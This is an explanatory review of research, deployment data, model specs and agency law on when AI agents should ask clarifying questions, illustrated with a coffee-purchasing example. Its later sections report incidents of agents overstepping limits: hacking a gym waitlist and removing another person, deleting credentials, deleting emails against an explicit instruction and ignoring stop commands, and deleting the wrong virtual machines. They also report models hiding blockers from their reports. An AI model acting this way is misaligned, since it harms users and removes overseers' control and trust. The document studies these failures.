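On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as having it from the start. By 30%, about three-quarters of the benefit was gone, and by 70% all of it was. One task asked for data in a format suited to spreadsheets, and without further detail the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. An agent that learned early that the user wanted CSV produced CSV. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

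Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search for it, and some of that work will still be useful. But on the tool-use tasks, the benefit at halfway was only 3 percentage points, or about one case in 28. The software tasks give better evidence that late input information helps, though late goal information helped there too.

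They explain the decline with a simple bound:

value of the answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

*C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. Agents can rewrite code, which may be why late answers still helped on the software tasks.

For a purchasing agent, how much of the job is done is probably a poor guide to when to ask. The agent needs to know whether the manager cares about this month's bill or the quarter's total before it places the order, but not while it collects offers. It can therefore gather the offers first and then ask a more concrete question, as long as it asks before it buys.

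Late answers often helped agents in Gulati and colleagues' experiments, which contradicts their abstract's claim that any type of answer arriving after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. On the software tasks, supplying a missing constraint 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%, and late information about goals and inputs also helped. On the tool-use tasks, success fell from 33% to 25% when information about inputs came late, which fits the claim but amounts to a difference of about two cases.

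The samples are small throughout. The goal result comes from 18 combinations of task and model, so 78% is 14 successes and 50% is nine. On the simulated office tasks, agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made no clear difference to success, but late answers wasted more work. When the answer came 10% of the way through the task, none of the agent's earlier actions were ones a fully informed agent would have skipped. When it came 90% of the way through, 22% were. Some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful, so 22% is an upper limit on the waste.

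### When agents choose the moment

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on incomplete office tasks in which the agent could ask questions at any time. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the agent to use its question tool.

| | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
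| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not reported |

The tool-use results suggest that both models that asked questions did so too late for questions about goals. This inference is indirect, because these were office tasks, where timing had no clear effect on success. GPT-5.2 asked a question in half the sessions, and Gulati and colleagues label it an "over-clarifier". That isn't obviously too many questions, since every task had something missing, although agents could fill some of the gaps themselves.

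The paper suggests that Claude did better because it asked higher-quality questions, though other differences between the models could explain the gap. But the paper's examples suggest that GPT-5.2 asked the better questions. GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal year or the calendar year, while Claude asked broader ones, such as what format the user wanted.

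### Turning a vague word into a choice

A good question about a vague word gives the person specific options. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, includes a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting it and, if so, in ascending or descending order. It had translated "organize" into a specific operation, so it could identify what was still undecided. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and how to handle their ID numbers, and took three turns to reach the sort order. CodeLlama 70B sorted the list by ID without asking anything.

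Vague words also seem to be hard for coding agents. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about *ClarEval*, gives a baseline success rate of 6.7% for tasks with ambiguous terms, 9.8% for those with missing goals and 10.4% for those with missing premises, compared with 89% for clarified tasks. Each kind of gap lowered the success rate by far more than the three rates differ from each other.

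### People who have no answer yet

Even a well-worded question fails if the person can't answer it. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that most research on clarification wrongly assumes users are experts whose complete preferences only need retrieving. Someone buying their first hiking boots can state a size and a budget, but may never have heard of lug depth, which affects what terrain they can safely walk on. A question about it would then get a guess at best.

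Borrowing from economics, they sort product features by what a person needs in order to form a preference:

- For a **search feature**, such as price or size, a question is enough.
- For an **experience feature**, the person needs to see examples, as with many matters of style.
- For a **credence feature**, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, the person needs an explanation.

The same feature can belong to different groups for different people. In a small study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference or request examples or an explanation. Nobody could answer all ten questions directly. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had requested, and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any written preference counted, so the study doesn't show how firmly people held these new preferences.

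Saracay and colleagues built a test called CoShop around this idea, with catalogs of clothes, movies and books. Each simulated shopper has a target item that a real customer bought or rated highly, but at first knows only a few of its features. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then researches the catalog and recommends five items. The shopper chooses among them using only the features it has learned to care about. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

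Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given every preference in advance. When it had to learn preferences through conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2's success rate was 57.0% with shoppers who could answer a question about any feature, but 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some features. Part of GPT-5.2's drop comes from the test's design, which makes questions useless for most features.

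The agents' prompt summarized the theory, but none of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already made clear. The agents showed examples, but often described them using features the shopper already knew about. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete catalog entries, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

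Finding the right item wasn't always enough either. In the clothing catalog, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the shopper chose it only 56% of the time. An office manager who sees all three coffee offers may likewise pick the 5 kg pack because nobody mentioned that 2 kg of it will go stale. To help the manager form a preference, an agent could ask about the budget, offer samples to compare the taste, and explain how long coffee keeps.

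Past purchases didn't replace this kind of conversation. When Saracay and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b the shoppers' histories, both models did worse in all three catalogs. Stronger models might use a history better, but it isn't safe to assume that an agent can learn what a manager wants from old invoices.

CoShop simplifies how people form preferences. The researchers choose one correct item for each shopper in advance, and shoppers learn about a feature from a single mention and never change their minds. A real manager's preference may depend on which examples the agent shows, so an agent that favors products at the top of a page could pass that bias on to the manager.

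### Rewarding a question for the information it brings

Language models learn mostly from being good at answering, which gives them little practice at deciding what to ask. One remedy is to score each question by how much its answer helps. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model called the clarifier watches another agent handle simulated customer-service requests. Training works like this:

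1. The clarifier reads the conversation so far, including the result of the agent's latest action.
2. It proposes several questions, and it can also decline to ask.
3. A simulated user answers each question, but reveals a detail only if the question is specific and relevant.
4. The training program measures how much each answer raises the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal.
5. It makes questions that scored above the group's average more likely in future, and the others less likely.

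The score in step 4 is

*R* = (1/*L*) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

where *L* is the length of the written goal in tokens. Dividing by *L* keeps long goals from producing larger scores just because they are long. By training step 200 the average reward was about 0.15, which means that an answer made each token of the goal about 16% more probable. Declining to ask scores zero. A distracting question can score below zero, so the clarifier has a reason to stay quiet.

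The trained clarifier raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task, or about 32 for each extra task completed, but added a net of only 0.3 steps because the answers saved other work. An untrained clarifier more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success.

The clarifier was trained only on retail tasks, but it helped more on airline tasks (5.4 points) than on new retail ones (1.4 points). The overall average gives the two groups equal weight, even though there were 50 airline tasks and 115 retail ones. Weighting by the number of tasks shrinks the gain from 3.7 points to about 2.6.

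Rewarding questions for looking good can work badly. Deng and colleagues trained another version in which a language model judged the quality of each question. With one of the agents, it did as well as their main version on retail tasks but cut success on airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%.

This method can miss unclear terms in loose business instructions because the clarifier looks for signs of trouble in the results of the agent's actions, such as a failed search for an order number. An order for 5 kg of coffee goes through without an error, so nothing would prompt the clarifier to ask what "cheap" meant in the instruction.

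It also rewards information whether or not the information matters. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of 16 equally likely departments to bill, or whether the manager wants a low monthly bill or a low quarterly cost. Learning the department multiplies the probability of the true goal by 16, while learning the preferred measure only doubles it, so the department question earns four times the reward (log 16 ÷ log 2). But if a wrong department costs $1 to fix and the wrong measure costs $40, the department question saves about 94 cents on average and the measure question saves $20, so the value-of-information rule would rank the measure question first.

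### Separating when to ask from what to ask

A model can learn to ask good questions and still ask them at the wrong times. CIGAsk, the training method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), therefore uses two rewards. The model was trained mainly on questions about financial tables. In one example, the user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" without giving a year, and the table covers both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for "more context", the user repeated the question, and the model answered wrongly. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

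The reward for *what* to ask compares the real conversation with a counterfactual one in which the user never replied:

information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

Both versions include the question, so the difference measures only what the reply contributed. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probabilities, because the scoring would change during training if the model scored its own questions. When the researchers let the model do its own scoring, the average answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, on a 0-to-1 scale of word overlap with the correct answer.

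The reward for *when* to ask depends on a human label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Based on these rewards alone, asking is the better choice when the chance that the request is ambiguous exceeds one in three. If that chance is *p*, the average reward is 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) for asking and −0.3*p* for not asking, and the two are equal at *p* = 1/3. The threshold does not depend on how much money a wrong answer would cost.

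Removing each reward in turn shows what it contributes:

| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Examples, then a reward for correct answers | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| The same, plus information gain | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| The same, plus the ambiguity reward instead | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Both added | **0.795** | **87%** | 26% |

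The ambiguity reward gets the model to ask, and information gain makes its questions more useful. But the model also asks about 26% of clear requests, and only 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous. In 100 typical requests, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its questions would be unnecessary. The same training did much better with a different starting model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

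The quality of the replies also matters. When Li and colleagues used a very small model as the simulated user, its replies often contradicted the user's intended meaning. In a check of eight cases, only one reply was right. The model in training then asked about just 46% of ambiguous requests, presumably because it had learned that asking rarely helps. An agent trained on hurried managers' replies might learn this too.

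### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A company that rents its model from a large provider usually can't retrain it this way, but it can change the prompt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has the agent report two numbers at every step, its confidence that its next action will help and its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score runs from 0 (only one possible interpretation) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). The agent must ask if the score is 0.5 or more.

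A single confidence score looks much the same for an agent choosing among 50 similar shirts as for one that doesn't know what color the user wants. The first should keep comparing shirts, while the second should ask the user. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues separate cases in a similar way by tracking the possible values of each field that a tool needs. This suits a missing quantity or delivery date better than a word like "cheap", which affects several fields but isn't one itself.

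In the shopping test, the two-number prompt raised the average F1 for asking (the same combination of precision and recall as in HiL-Bench) from a low 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. Half of the instructions were incomplete, so an agent that asked every time would have scored 0.67. Only GLM-4.7 scored higher, at 0.76. GPT-5.1 asked about only 11% of the incomplete instructions.

The extra reporting also distracts the agent. Average task success across all the study's tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. In some failed runs, the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and very little on what to do next. Business instructions nearly always leave some preference unstated, so an agent that followed the 0.5 rule literally might ask about almost every order.

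### A separate agent to look for gaps

Having a second agent look for gaps avoids some of that distraction. In *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), one agent explores and edits the code while another monitors the work and looks for missing information. The pair solved 69.4% of software tasks with incomplete descriptions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. Both setups used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the improvement came from dividing the work.

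*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports that an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8% of the tasks, while one with complete descriptions solved 70.4%. The pair recovered almost all of that difference. It asked questions in 68.8% of tasks, about three in each, or roughly 14 for every extra task solved. At $5 a question, each extra task would cost about $72, which is worth paying to fix an important bug but not to settle a minor choice such as which coffee to buy.

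The pair was also good at recognizing when it didn't need to ask. It solved 76.9% of the tasks where it didn't ask anything, almost the same as the 77.6% for the agent that couldn't ask. The pair asked mostly in the early and middle stages of a task, whereas the single agent asked 44% of its questions late. A pair using another model, Kimi K2.6, also solved 69.4% but averaged 8.7 questions per task, so splitting the work doesn't by itself keep the number of questions down.

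*CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that this scaffold often misses necessary questions because it relies on the model to decide whether to ask. *CONTRA* instead searches broadly for possible questions, then strictly checks which ones would change the program's behavior. With a limit of five questions, it had the best F1 for asking with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

### Vague goals have no answer key

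The training methods all require information that a vague goal lacks. Deng and colleagues' method needs the user's true goal in writing, and CIGAsk needs a correct answer and a label for ambiguity. These methods can probably help an agent learn to ask for a missing spending limit. It is less clear what they would reward when a manager says "prioritize cheap" and hasn't decided how much taste is worth, and nobody has tested them on instructions like that.

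One way around this is to score the result instead of the match to a hidden goal. A company could record which orders managers later changed, returned or complained about, and reward questions that reduce the resulting losses, minus a penalty for each interruption. This would count the $40 mistake more heavily than the $1 one. It would still miss problems that no one reports, such as coffee that people stop drinking.

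*CONTRA*'s check on whether an answer would change the result may carry over to purchasing more easily. As with the two rankings of top customers, an agent could compare the orders that result from different meanings of "cheap". If the orders differ, the agent could show them to the manager instead of asking for a definition, though it would still miss any meaning left out of the comparison.

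## What deployed agents do with unclear requests

In real use, unlike in most of the tests so far, nobody marks what an instruction leaves out, so usage records can't show whether an agent asked about the right thing. They do show how often it asks and how people respond.

### How often Claude Code stops

Anthropic's autonomy study includes data from late 2025 to early 2026 on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent works in turns, and a turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

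On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the blog of Cosmic JS, a software company. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on these goals as on the simplest ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

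Complexity is also different from vagueness. A request to write a compiler can be complex but fully specified, while "keep it stocked" is simple but vague. Because the study sorts tasks by complexity, it doesn't show that the agent asks more when the request is less clear.

The reasons for stopping are more informative. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common reasons:

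| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | **13%** | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
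| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

On the most complex goals, Claude Code asks about an unclear request in about one turn in 50, if the mix of reasons for stopping is the same for those goals and both sets of figures count the same stops. The true rate is probably higher, because when Claude Code offers a choice between approaches, it is sometimes also asking what the person wants. For example, an agent told to make a page faster might ask whether to shrink the images or drop the animations, which is a good way to learn what the user would give up for speed.

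Users most often interrupt to supply missing context, which suggests that the agent also missed some chances to ask for it. But users may have thought of that context only after seeing the agent go wrong.

### From approving to watching

People supervise Claude Code differently as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as new users checking each action in advance, while experienced ones watch and step in when something looks wrong. The product's settings may contribute, since Claude Code requires approval until the user changes the default.

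Watching the agent works less well when it makes assumptions silently, because the user has to notice the misreading while the agent is acting on it. Programmers can check by running the code or reading the changes. They are also often at the keyboard. A later analysis by Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. But a manager who has delegated the coffee order may not check it until the delivery arrives.

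Some products now let an agent work until it meets a stated condition, which gives it even fewer chances to ask questions. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani advises users of these modes in Codex and Claude Code to replace vague goals, such as a better user experience, with conditions that software can check, such as a page that responds in under a second. The user then has to choose the proxy before the work starts, but it can still be a poor one, since an agent could reach the one-second target by removing half the page.

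### What usage logs can't show

A log doesn't show which questions an agent should have asked but didn't. The researchers who removed details on purpose knew what was missing, but Anthropic doesn't know what its users left out of their requests. If Claude Code picks one meaning without asking and the user never notices, the session looks successful.

The classifications also come from Claude, and privacy rules prevent the researchers from checking them against the underlying conversations. The study covers one developer's models, and Claude Code's users overwhelmingly write software.

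It also reports that in a sample of almost a million actions by agents on Anthropic's public API (the service through which other companies use its models), only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Asking first often isn't worthwhile when an agent can easily undo a mistake, but this figure counts single actions, not whole jobs. A purchasing agent might look at 49 web pages and then place one order it can't cancel. Only 2% of its actions would be irreversible, even though that order determines whether the office gets the right coffee.

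### How people take being asked

A user can be tired of approval prompts ("may I run this command?") and still want clarifying questions, so the rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that people want agents to consult them less.

More direct complaints followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The French article *« Pratiquement inutilisable »* ("practically unusable") reports that early testers disliked how the model cut long tasks short and asked questions they couldn't always answer. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make the models pleasant to work with.

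These reactions come from people who chose to comment on a new model, so they don't show how most users feel about being asked questions. Still, the complaint about unanswerable questions fits the shopping study in which people needed examples or explanations before they could state a preference.

### A loose request: the gym class

People also object when an agent should have asked and didn't. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, an August 2026 column, relays a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC about a user named Andrew. According to the column, Andrew was using Claude and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and his request was "move me to the top of the list". The agent booked the class, but it also hacked the waitlist to move him up and removed another person who was ahead of him.

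"Top of the list" is much more precise than "cheap" because the agent could easily check whether Andrew had reached that position. But the request didn't say which ways of getting there were acceptable, such as asking the gym or watching for cancellations. A more precise goal wouldn't have helped, and might have made the shortcut more attractive. TechRadar's columnist now adds a safeguard to every agent prompt, and asks whether the AI is to blame if people don't define its boundaries.

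A person given the same errand would hardly need such a boundary. The agent could have said that the class was full and asked whether to keep looking for a free place. It shouldn't have needed to ask whether it could remove someone else, because ordinary norms rule that out, just as the worker knows to walk around the vase without asking.

"Clean up" can cause similar trouble. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an example from a paper on overeager coding agents. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, gets a cleanup job and deletes every file it finds, including the only copy of a set of production credentials. The extent of the job is unclear, and asking which files to keep would have resolved it.

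### Clear instructions that agents broke

In the best-known inbox incident of 2026, an agent acted against a clear instruction. On February 23, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to a real email account. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting anyway and continued after Yue told it to stop. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

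The same setup had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. SmarterArticles suggests that the rule was lost when the software condensed the much larger real inbox to fit the model's working memory. When Yue asked, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. The rule may still have been lost, since the agent may have just agreed with what Yue had told it.

A clarifying question would have added nothing, because Yue had already answered it in the instruction. A limit outside the model, such as an account that let the agent read messages but not delete them, could have saved the emails.

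In another incident, a clear instruction became unclear during the job. A user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), identified by number. The model couldn't find those numbers where it looked, so it chose three other machines, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. Forkast cites OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, as the source for the incident.

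The user had left nothing out of the instruction. The problem appeared only when the names turned out to be missing, and that was the time to ask. An agent that checks for ambiguity only before it starts would have missed it.

### What the one-in-five figure measures

News of such incidents often comes with a statistic, that agents exceed their users' authority 19.2% of the time. It comes from an experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, who collected 44 real cases of agents going too far and expanded them into 286 test tasks. They define authority separately for each task, with a contract in three parts:

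- the person's instruction
- the criteria for completing it
- a list of specific actions that the person did not authorize

An agent goes out of bounds if it takes any action on the list, even if the action does no harm and the agent completes the task. In one task, a user lets the agent look for help on a programming forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but it exceeds its authority by first posting some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

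The researchers ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents overstepped in 1,315 of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. The tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use.

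The paper also doesn't measure how often unclear wording causes violations. Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of pressure that can lead an agent to commit a violation, but they don't report how many tasks or violations belong to each kind. One kind is a vague scope, where the instruction gives an outcome but not its extent or stopping point. Another is a phrase with two plausible readings. A third is a volume of material so large that the agent loses track of an early limit, which resembles the case of Yue's inbox. At most 168 of the 286 tasks could depend on unclear wording, because the other 118 use malicious text planted by a third party, and the true number is probably much lower.

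Sometimes it was unclear even afterward whether an agent had done more than it was authorized to do. One user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the instruction, while the AI judge classified it as harmless context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both assessed.

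The experiment helps show how asking the user might have changed the incidents. Agents that consulted the user before finishing took forbidden actions in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But it may overstate the benefit of asking, because the simulated user refused every forbidden action the agent proposed, and a hurried manager might say yes.

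Many of the questions also came too late to prevent the first violation. In 313 runs, an agent both exceeded its authority and asked the user something. In 214 of them, it asked only after it had first exceeded its authority. A company that counts how often its agents consult people would give them credit for those late questions.

Agents finished the job in 1,209 of the 1,315 runs in which they overstepped, so checking the final result would not have caught most violations either. The user would have to look at how the agent did the work or rely on the agent to report the violation.

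### Obstacles that go unmentioned

Relying on an agent's own account of its work became harder to justify in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the two new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. The system card's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had apparently run into the problem and left it out of the report.

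Under the heading "Blocker Deception", OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses models leaving obstacles out of their reports. A model could do this to look successful or because it has learned to write short, confident summaries, and the reader is misled in both cases.

The size of the problem is harder to judge. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a news report that Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that the headline omits what Astra is being compared with. The starting rate also matters, because a rise from 1% to 2% would be a nuisance, while a rise from 20% to 40% would make the agent's reports nearly useless for checking its work.

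Agents often have to make an assumption when they run into an obstacle. Suppose a sales director asks for the top customers based on the latest sales file, and the file is missing. The agent might make the list from last quarter's file instead. If it mentions the substitution, the director can send the right file, but otherwise the director has no reason to doubt the list.

Agents are probably even less reliable at disclosing how they interpreted a word. A missing file produces an error message that the agent can report, but reading "top" as "highest revenue" produces no error, and the agent may never treat it as a choice. OpenAI's tests didn't cover this, but in the data-analysis experiments, models often didn't mention another possible reading.

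OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex. A company can also use ordinary software to list every failed step from the agent's activity log, so that a missing file appears in the report even if the model doesn't mention it.

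## Should an agent ask before it acts? The written rules and the arguments

AI companies make fixes for particular products, as OpenAI did for Codex, and also publish general rules for their models, including when to ask about an unclear request and when to carry on. These rules are worth knowing because their writers have seen a great many requests go wrong, though the rules don't show how agents behave. Judges have dealt with the same problem among human agents since the nineteenth century.

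### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) told its models that when a user's intent was unclear, they should offer "a robust answer or a safe guess" if they could, state their assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. Agents had to be more careful and limit the expected harm from misunderstandings they couldn't undo. But they also had to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

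That default works where reasonable people agree, as they do about not breaking the vase. It is less useful for interpreting "cheap", because there is no average view on whether an office should spend $20 or $48 on coffee this month.

Besides deciding whether to ask or guess, an agent can change the plan so that a mistake would do less harm. In one of the examples, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply still asks, but it offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them.

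These rules differ in how easily they can be overridden. Nobody can override a root-level rule, users can explicitly override a user-level rule, and context alone can override a guideline. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rule about stating assumptions and asking questions as a guideline, the weakest kind. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but it may make little difference in practice because users could already approve particular side effects.

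The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec puts faithfulness to human intent first. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should grasp what people want instead of following their words literally. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need judgment for situations their instructions don't address. This gives an agent more room to interpret "prioritize cheap", whether sensibly or wrongly. However, under a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model may help users think about what they would want on reflection but shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have made. For example, a purchasing agent that is 90% sure the manager would approve a contract still doesn't have the manager's approval. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

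Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment because rules don't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. They grant that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and they think rules make most sense when errors are very serious. The constitution asks Claude to request clarification when a task is truly ambiguous. On long jobs, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, and the best time to pause is usually just before a destructive action. An agent that follows this advice can still ask too late, because in the timing experiments a missing goal could spoil the work well before anything irreversible happened.

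The companies' prompting guides for businesses that build agents, however, sometimes discourage asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025) includes a sample prompt that tells the agent not to ask people to confirm its assumptions. The agent should instead act on the most reasonable assumption and document it afterward, because it can always adjust later. That is usually true of code, but not of an order for 5 kg of coffee. The guide does recommend that a shopping agent stop to ask at a much lower level of doubt when using its payment tool than when using its search tool.

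Anthropic's guide for its Claude 4 models includes two opposing sample prompts. One tells the agent to infer the most useful action and take it, while the other tells it to research and recommend until the user clearly asks for action. Two purchasing agents built on the same model could therefore handle the same loose instruction differently, and the manager may never see the prompt that caused the difference.

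### Five hundred tons of sugar

In 1864 a Liverpool merchant named Joseph Livingston ordered 500 tons of sugar from a firm of commission agents in Mauritius and set a maximum price. He added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons within the price limit, so they shipped that, and Livingston refused to take it. He had meant a single cargo of roughly 500 tons, but the agents thought they could fill the order in parts.

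In *Ireland v. Livingston*, decided on April 30, 1872, the House of Lords ruled for the agents after a lower appeal court had sided with Livingston. Livingston was the principal (the person an agent acts for), and his letter gave an order that could be read in two ways. If an agent honestly acts on one meaning of such an order, the principal can't reject the result by saying that he meant the other. Judges had themselves read the letter differently, so it was hard to blame the agents for their reading.

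A question to Livingston would have taken weeks to arrive, and his answer weeks more to come back, while sugar prices moved. Under the cost rule, that delay makes the agents' decision look better than it would today.

Courts elsewhere adopted the principle, including a New York court in *Kinnear v. Powell*, an 1893 dispute over a shipping charter. That court added a condition, reasoning that the defendants would have escaped liability for an ambiguous phrase if it had appeared in the plaintiff's own instructions. By that reasoning, an AI agent that introduces a new ambiguity when it rewrites a manager's request as a plan has a weaker excuse than one that misread the manager's words.

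The English Court of Appeal narrowed the rule in *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), which concerned a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. Lord Justice Robert Goff held that anyone who relies on their own reading of an ambiguous document must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. He added that if the ambiguity is plain on the face of the instructions, it may well be right for an agent to ask for clarification before acting, if time permits, especially with modern communications. By that reasoning, guessing becomes harder to defend as asking gets quicker. An AI agent can send a question in a second, but answering it still takes as much of a manager's attention as it did in 1983.

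Under section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of American agency law, an agent has authority to act on a reasonable understanding of the principal's words and objectives at the time it decides what to do. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of.

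An office buyer who remembers being told to keep the monthly bill down therefore can't use the vagueness of "cheap" as an excuse. It is less clear how this would apply to software with access to ten years of the company's email. An agent could find in seconds a remark from 2019 that a person couldn't be expected to recall, so a court might reasonably expect the agent to look for it.

These rules determine only who pays for a misunderstanding, not whether the agent should have asked. Livingston, for example, lost the case and was left with sugar he didn't want.

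### When the agent is software

The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. So a manager can't recover the price of stale coffee from an AI purchasing agent, and Ireland's defense is unnecessary. The office bears the loss unless its contract with the software's provider shifts it.

The supplier is also likely to hold the office to the order. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a case from Ceylon, the test of an agent's apparent authority was whether a reasonable businessman would feel justified in accepting the agent's assurance of authority. If courts apply a similar test to software, a roaster that receives an ordinary order for 5 kg of coffee can probably rely on it, whatever the manager meant by "cheap".

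In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so the law should hold them to objective standards of conduct. That would make Goff's test easier to apply than the one from 1872, because a court can ask whether a reading of "cheap" was reasonable without deciding whether a language model held it in good faith.

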